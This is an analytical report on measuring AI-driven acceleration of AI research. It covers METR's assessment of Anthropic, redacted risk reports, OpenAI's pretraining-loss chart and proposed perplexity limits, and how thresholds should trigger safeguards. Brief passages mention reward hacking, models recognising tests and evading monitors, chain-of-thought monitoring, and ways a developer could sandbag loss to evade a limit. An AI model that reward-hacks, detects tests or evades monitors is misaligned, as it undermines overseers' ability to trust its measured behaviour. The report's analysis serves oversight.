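| Overall pace of progress | Train towards the tests behind the index | Several months to a year |

Usage and code counts come first because any employee can inflate them alone, and employees are known to have done so. Usage is the easier of the two to inflate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. A measure that can grow so much faster than output leaves plenty of room for waste, though not all of the difference is waste. A count of code changes that people carefully review might belong below surveys.

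The overall pace of progress ranks as the hardest measure to game because no employee can shift it by working or answering questions differently. A company can still shift it by training its models to do well on the benchmarks in the index, so this ranking holds only if the index includes tests that developers have not targeted.

The measures that are hardest to game are also the slowest. Salesforce's tracking tool updated each person's spending every 15 minutes, whereas the app-store figures on use cover the first three months after launch. At a doubling time of 105 days, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in those three months. A change in the pace of progress shows up only after several new models. The slower measures are harder to game because every stage between a line of code and a product in use takes time and gives someone a chance to reject the work.

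Analysts can make a fast count harder to game by reading the activity it counts. The language model that Gong and colleagues used agreed closely with human judges, and a company could run a similar one as soon as the month ended. That would catch repeated questions and personal chat. It would be less able to catch the prototypes that the Microsoft engineer threw away, because they look like ordinary work until someone later notices that nobody used them.

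## Who can see what happens inside the labs

A company can check what became of those prototypes, but outsiders cannot. Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence that would show how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Test scores for unreleased models would reveal progress months before a launch. Compute records would show whether a company had handed research to AI agents or paid for larger experiments. Research methods would show how much the company's algorithms had improved, and staff data would show how much of the work people still did.

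Companies keep all of this secret because it is valuable to competitors. A rival who learned a new training method could copy it, and one who knew how a company divided its compute could guess which approaches were working. As a result, the public has had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts. The main exception so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

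### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change AI had caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to a list from METR that Mowshowitz quotes, the team interviewed about 15 employees, went through benchmark, compute and staffing records, and saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

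METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

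Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

The published evidence for this conclusion is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

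The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because index points have no fixed size. The farther apart the hardest tasks are on the scale, the more points a model gains by mastering a few more of them, and the faster recent progress looks. AECI alone therefore cannot distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling, and METR's central estimate also rests on its other evidence.

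METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later increase look too large. If the recent pace is right and the true factor is 1.4, Anthropic's earlier pace was about 36% faster than those scores suggested. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then reflect more test-specific skill, and Anthropic's series would be the better guide. This second explanation would be more likely if competitors' scores dropped more than Anthropic's on new tasks that no developer had trained on.

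### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is a subjective judgment. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. According to one researcher, staff used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and AI now lets them test many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration.

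*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This makes sense if the causes multiply and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, because AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With the same 80% share, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2 if the overall factor were 1.3, and 2.4 if it were 3. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, it contributes a factor of less than about 1.4 to a doubled pace.

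So far, AI has mostly helped people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### How unreleased models changed the trend

Public data only cover models up to the latest launch, and by then a company may already be using a better model internally. METR could also place unreleased models on the timeline, using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees.

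An invented example shows why these extra models matter. Suppose a company's index score was 150 in October 2025 and had been rising by 10 points a year. Six months later the company releases a model that scores 160, 5 points above the old trend. This could be a single jump before progress returns to its old rate, or the pace could have doubled.

| Date | Score after a single jump | Score at a doubled pace |
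|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| April 2026 | 160 | 160 |
| July 2026 | 162.5 | 165 |
| October 2026 | 165 | 170 |

The April model fits both explanations. An October model that scored 170 would be evidence for the doubled pace, but if the company kept it for internal use, outsiders would not know about it and would still be debating the April result, perhaps for months. Real scores are uncertain by a few points, so evaluators would want several such models before ruling out a jump.

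Something similar happened with Anthropic, whose public models alone fitted a single jump, at Claude Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card (a document that accompanies a new model), to about 1.9. The increase is small, but the new points made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. The data don't rule out an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

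### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, but METR was allowed to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The table compares what METR examined with what it could publish.

| Subject | What METR examined | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The AECI trend and its uncertainty |
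| Training compute | Compute used in each domain | The conclusion that faster growth in compute was not the cause |
| Algorithms | Estimates of algorithmic progress | No estimates |
| Bottlenecks | Analysis of what might slow progress | The conclusion that there was no obvious bottleneck |
| Future models | Forecasts of a model's metrics | No forecasts |
| AI's contribution | Speed-up analyses and interviews | The estimate of about 80%, a few remarks from staff and an informal poll |

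The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining evidence was largely a benchmark index. METR had spent eleven weeks with records of real research work, but the public did not get a field measure it could check or follow over time. All the distortions that affect benchmarks can still affect the main published number, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

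The best-known public field evidence, the twelvefold gain that the company's staff reported, is weak. The figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Even people close to METR have to take its judgment on trust. Cotra works there but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. She notes that the public version omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues still revised their forecasts sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

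METR's staff saw the evidence, kept control of their methods and conclusions, and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. These are reasons to give their judgment considerable weight. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could check whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

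The public had to rely less on METR in earlier reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it could discuss each of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of the four covered commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. By November, METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

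Outside evidence has also become less useful, because the question is now how fast a company is improving the models it has not released. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the company's evidence, but it also had its own tests of Opus 4.6 to rely on. Anyone with access to a released model can run such tests, but they cannot show how quickly unreleased models are improving.

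### Two versions of the same report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a public version can leave out without being false. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

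METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than 2". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it was equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.2, and readers could not tell from it that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already have passed 2. According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

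This matters most near a safety threshold, where the difference between 1.97 and 1.2 could determine whether people outside Anthropic start preparing. The company could have published its central estimate and its doubts about that estimate without revealing any research methods.

### What Anthropic published in September

On 17 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic published a snapshot of the share of its research that AI systems lead, its oversight of agents and its compute allocation. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the AI-led share was 26%. The oversight measurement also covers people's ability to intervene in what agents do on Anthropic's systems.

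The 26% figure measures adoption, not uplift. Suppose it is weighted by how long the work would take people. If Claude did its 26% without any human effort and people did the other 74% at their old speed, Anthropic would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). Cotra estimates an uplift closer to 10 times. If that is right, most of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

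The share of work that AI leads can depend heavily on how tasks are weighted. In a hypothetical company, AI leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 tasks that each take ten hours. AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work by time. Readers could compare two companies' published shares only if both companies defined and weighted the work in the same way.

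The compute figures could help resolve the dispute over how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from larger experiments. The figures would need to separate experiments from final training runs, and outsiders would need some assurance of their accuracy. METR had planned to check a related figure, the division of Anthropic's compute between capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, so METR's work does not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

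### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a warning about rapid progress would defeat its purpose if it helped other developers speed up.

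Critics accept some redaction. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth it if Anthropic would not have allowed the assessment otherwise. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research requests much less revealing information. It wants Anthropic to disclose the questions in a staff survey on productivity and how long people spent answering, and to give its own view of the speed-up, precisely defined. Ideally Anthropic would also give its reasons, even if it had to redact some of them.

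Labs have a strong case for keeping their methods secret, but a much weaker one for keeping their rates of progress secret. If Anthropic revealed that its algorithms were improving 2.5 times as fast as before, a competitor would learn that such a gain was possible but not how to achieve it. That knowledge has some value, because it might persuade the competitor to invest more in automation, but METR's headline figure has already revealed much of it. A competitor would learn even less from the wording of a survey question.

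Companies could also publish sensitive figures after a delay, once competitors had less to gain from them. But a delay long enough to protect a secret may be too long for them to serve as a warning, since time horizons now more than triple in six months. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen after an internal advance and before its disclosure.

### Ways to let outsiders in

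Voluntary figures are the fastest remedy because a company can publish them whenever it likes, but it can also choose the most flattering ones. In June, Anthropic reported that on an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speed-up had risen from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came days after the company had filed to go public. A company may want to show investors rapid progress before it sells shares, or to look slow when it faces regulation. A fixed schedule and definitions would make it harder for companies to publish only when the numbers suit them.

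Embedded evaluators can check such figures against internal records. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like the three it published. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have backed the idea. Evaluators have already done similar but narrower work. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research.

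A permanent team would not have to start afresh each time. At the current doubling time, time horizons grew about 1.7-fold during METR's stay at Anthropic. METR can also pay for much of this work without the companies, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But evaluators still need each company to admit them, and Anthropic's right to redact would have limited what a permanent team could publish just as much. The two sides could agree on a list of publishable results before work begins, such as the acceleration factor, the growth rate of experiment compute and the evaluators' estimate of AI's contribution. The company could then withhold the methods behind those results, but not the results themselves, even if they were unfavorable.

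A government could instead require companies to report in confidence. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements for developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters, and METR responded with suggestions on testing and security. A reporting requirement would cover companies that never invite an evaluator, and officials could ask every company the same questions. They could also see the most sensitive records, such as compute allocation, without revealing them to competitors. However, officials would need the expertise to interpret the data and the security to protect it. The public would have to trust the government's judgment, much as it now trusts METR's.

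To avoid exposing individual companies, a trusted body could collect everyone's figures and publish only an industry aggregate. This works poorly when there are few companies. With two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An average can also hide the company that matters most. If four developers had acceleration factors of 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1, the average would be 1.35, which sounds much less urgent than a doubling. Publishing the highest value without a name would give a better warning, though competitors could probably guess whose it was.

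The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena does not need the company's consent, and it could obtain existing evidence sooner than a new reporting law. But Congress would have to repeat it to follow a trend. It might also make companies more reluctant to admit evaluators or to put their doubts in writing. The private Risk Report was useful to METR because Anthropic had recorded such a doubt there, writing that it might already have passed a factor of 2.

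## Pretraining loss as an early internal measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training. METR's public report on Anthropic had not included this kind of record.

Pretraining loss is neither a benchmark nor a field measure. It has no list of tasks, and so no answers to memorise, and it does not measure how researchers work. A company also has the figure early, before it turns the model into an assistant, tests it and releases it.

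### Calculating loss and perplexity

A language model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the evaluator averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities:

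loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose the probabilities for four tokens are 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is the average of these, 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the last token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.98 and a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's chart shows "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

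Better prediction also allows better compression, because a token takes fewer bits to store if the model gave it a high probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this equivalence. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a compressor on a huge body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. Companies apply one of these techniques, reinforcement learning, after pretraining, so it has no effect on pretraining loss.

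### OpenAI's data and proposal

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same held-out sample of its own code. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and the unreleased model had a much lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

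GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (strictly, the geometric mean). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. David Manheim (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In the passage, Pachocki admits not knowing what those capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them today.

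Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as the loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, normally inside the company.

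The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. OpenAI staff who answered Manheim stressed that the company had not made a specific proposal.

Pretraining loss is appealing for tracking AI research automation partly because it works the same way whether people or AI systems developed the training method. It also covers more than training compute does, since a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the company trains on no more chips than before. A METR employee, speaking personally, told Mowshowitz's readers that loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

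### A sevenfold break in the trend

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The ratio is uncertain because few models come after the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on the fitting method.

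The difference greatly affects a forecast. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, which is 0.176 above the top of Pachocki's range, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. The table shows how long it would take for the loss to fall to the top of that range.

| Pace of the fall | Loss per year | Time from 0.876 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 8 years |
| Four times as fast | 0.088 | 2 years |
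| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 14 months |
| Ten times as fast | 0.220 | 10 months |

But a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. METR thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence, so a break of this size should also have appeared in capability scores. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break at that time.

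METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Models differ in how well they use those tokens. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at reasoning until 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026, an index could have risen steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. This hypothesis fits what happened in 2024, when Epoch's index began rising faster as reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's loss barely moved.

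The break also doesn't show that AI was the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that METR left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of human research and used the computing power it had accumulated. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, but does not insist that it is true.

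If gw is right, both of METR's lines are misleading, because the stalled years make the old pace look too slow and the catching up makes the new one look too fast. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the whole period from two years before February 2026 to nine months after it, well under half the recent pace.

Anthropic's data provide a partial check, since nobody has suggested that its pretraining stalled. Its chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling. So gw's explanation probably accounts for some of the sevenfold figure, but Anthropic, which had no backlog to work through, may also have sped up somewhat.

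Compute records would help to show why the loss fell. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 each time the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold. A fall of 0.15 would then require a thousandfold increase. If OpenAI had used 100 times as much compute, better algorithms would account for only a factor of 10. If it had used 10 times as much, they would account for a factor of 100, and it would be more urgent to know how much of the algorithmic research AI had done. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the contributions from compute and algorithms.

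The data also have technical weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer tends to put more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and progress before the break would look too slow. But OpenAI changed the tokenizer almost two years before the break, so the change cannot have caused the break.

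### Similar losses, different capabilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through technical choices, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

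The evidence for the first of these is strong. The table combines Kaplan's comparison, as oaoage gives it, with public scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index (AECI) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. In that time the loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress at the old pace, while Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Epoch's scores are independent of both companies and differ from Anthropic's by at most about two points.

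A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. The limit would also have allowed almost all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, 26 points on Epoch's index.

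The same table partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. So loss seems to predict capability among models with similar later training. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge that later training lets a model access. If that is correct, a sharp fall in loss is an early sign of gains that will appear in full only after reinforcement learning.

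Kaplan's concern about pushing developers towards reinforcement learning is harder to test. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems too, and METR's findings on reward hacking are an example of what can go wrong when a model learns to maximise a score. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would have a reason to use reinforcement learning much more. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says that a solid science of alignment does not yet exist.

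### Tokenizers and comparisons between companies

Manheim objects that per-token loss depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token contains less information and is easier to predict. Without an adjustment for this, Anthropic's models would appear much closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, so the negative logarithms add up to 1,125 for each. The first company divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,750.

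| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of negative logarithms | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Tokens | 1,250 | 1,750 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Loss per word | 1.125 | 1.125 |

By loss per token, the second company has already passed Pachocki's range, while the first is at about the level of GPT-4o. Measuring loss per word instead removes this difference. OpenAI staff told Manheim that such an adjustment was not hard, and Manheim accepts that the phrase "other measurements" allows for it. The complaint is partly that it is unfair to make competitors explain why a proposed common rule needs correcting.

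Each company also measures loss on its own code, which may be more repetitive than another company's. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes. Even the slopes depend on the tokenizer, because dividing by more tokens also makes each yearly fall smaller. The ratio of a company's new slope to its old one avoids this problem as long as the company keeps the same tokenizer and text, so METR's factor of seven is in that respect more comparable between companies than the losses are.

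In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could quite easily create a single dataset for all companies to use. This would also prevent developers from choosing the text. The dataset would have to remain secret, because companies could otherwise train on it and lower the loss without any wider improvement.

### Raising the loss on purpose

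Companies have no obvious reason to fake a low loss internally, since they rely on it to make decisions about expensive training runs. A binding limit on loss would give them a reason to make it look higher than it is. This resembles the incentive to score low on a safety test, whereas the usual problem with benchmarks is inflated scores.

Larsen and colleagues use an extreme case to show how easy it could be to raise a model's loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to any token that contains it. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one Z in the test text gives the model an infinite loss, however capable it is at everything else. Anyone checking would notice that immediately, but a milder version could also work. If a model lowers the probability it gives to one in every hundred tokens from 50% to one in a million, its loss rises by about 0.13,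 which would cancel out ten months of progress at the recent pace.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model a little further to see whether it quickly recovers an ability that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be disputed, because a company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or use an unusual tokenizer. It could also move some code from pretraining to a later stage, which would raise the loss auditors measured on code, even though the finished model might be just as good at programming. Raschka mentions that developers already adjust the share of code in the training data.

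Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that loss is very easy to game because a developer could raise it while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Manheim replied that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages predictions on a known dataset. Such sabotage is the main concern under a binding limit.

### Unused algorithmic progress

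A limit on loss also leaves companies free to keep improving their algorithms. Larsen and colleagues call the progress not yet used in a model an overhang. Someone could steal or leak it, which would speed up other developers. If the companies relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, a model could quickly return to near the original trend.

At the recent pace, a year-long limit would delay a fall in loss of about 0.16, as long as research continued as before. The first model trained afterwards might make up the whole fall at once. Without the limit, the same progress would have been spread over several models, and evaluators could have tested each one before the next. Kaplan makes a related point, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The problem would be worse if AI systems took over more of the research, because algorithms would then improve faster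 during the pause.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal, even a simple version where companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They argue that delay has value in itself. An overhang does net harm only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Almost every other way of slowing AI down also creates an overhang. Pachocki's version creates a smaller one than a limit on overall capability would, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining.

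That exemption is also the proposal's largest gap. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still better systems despite the limit. They think this makes the proposal incomplete, but harmful only if it crowds out better measures. A modest standard could establish the principle, and companies could add to it as people discovered its flaws. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki does not name one. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic progress.

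They also have an answer to one of the difficulties Pachocki concedes, that a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger. They think AI development should slow down now in any case, so the exact level matters little to them. This reasoning would not work for someone who would accept a pause only when a specific danger was near, because neither GPT-4o's 0.904 nor Pachocki's 0.68 indicates whether a model can run a research project or evade its monitors.

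We also don't know how low the loss can go. Some tokens, such as a programmer's arbitrary name for a variable, remain hard to predict however good the model is. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Equal steps on the chart may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, and a straight line will eventually stop being a good forecast.

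### Forecasting with loss and limiting it

Loss works best as a forecast inside one company, where researchers can keep the tokenizer and test text fixed and know how much compute went into each model. A sharp fall is a good reason to expect a stronger model and to prepare tests before reinforcement learning begins. But a flat loss should not reassure researchers, as the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 showed.

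Outsiders get much less warning. The trend broke in February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until November. At the current pace, models' time horizons double about two and a half times in those nine months. OpenAI could not have been sure of a new trend from one or two models, but it would have known months before anyone else. Cotra and Mowshowitz urged other companies to publish their figures. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if the figures are not comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most.

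Besides a reliable trend, a binding limit needs a common text for measuring loss, a correction for tokenizers, auditors with access to the training data, and some rule for reinforcement learning and unused algorithms. Kaplan would track several other measures alongside loss, and Pachocki's wording allows for them. Even with all of these in place, a company under a limit could report one loss to the auditors and guide its research with another, measured on its own text. Auditors would need to see both, because the company would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for a model that had become worse only on the official text.

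## How thresholds turn measurements into decisions

A limit on pretraining loss would be a threshold policy, a rule that requires specified safeguards or decisions once AI is measured or expected to reach a certain level. The leading AI companies already have such policies for AI research automation, though they use measures other than pretraining loss.

A threshold policy has five parts. The level that matters is the point at which continuing without new safeguards would be dangerous. The indicator is what the company measures to see how close it is to that level, and the trigger is the reading at which it has to act. The interval is the time between tests. The response is the work the company must finish before models reach the level that matters.

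Suppose a company wants stronger security in place before its models reach a time horizon of 160 hours. It tests its best model every 90 days, and the security work takes 180 days. It still has to choose which test result will trigger that work.

### Why the trigger must be below the level that matters

If the company waited for a reading of 160 hours, it would start six months of work on the day it needed the result. It could also find out late, because a model might pass the trigger the day after a test. The company would then learn of it 90 days later and finish its response 180 days after that. Models keep improving during those 270 days, so the highest safe trigger is

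trigger = *L* / 2^((*I* + *R*)/*D*)

where *L* is the level that matters, *I* the interval between tests, *R* the response time and *D* the doubling time. At 105 days per doubling, time horizons double 2.57 times in 270 days and grow by a factor of 5.9. The trigger for a 160-hour level is therefore about 27 hours.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Days to cover | Growth in that time | Trigger for a 160-hour level |
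|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 270 | 5.9 | 27 hours |
| Tests every 30 days | 210 | 4.0 | 40 hours |
| Tests every 180 days | 360 | 10.8 | 15 hours |
| Response takes 90 days | 180 | 3.3 | 49 hours |
| Results arrive 180 days late | 450 | 19.5 | 8 hours |
| Doubling time of 210 days | 270 | 2.4 | 66 hours |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 270 | 9.6 | 17 hours |

Shortening the response by a day helps as much as shortening the interval between tests by a day. A company that finds monthly testing too expensive could instead do part of the security work in advance.

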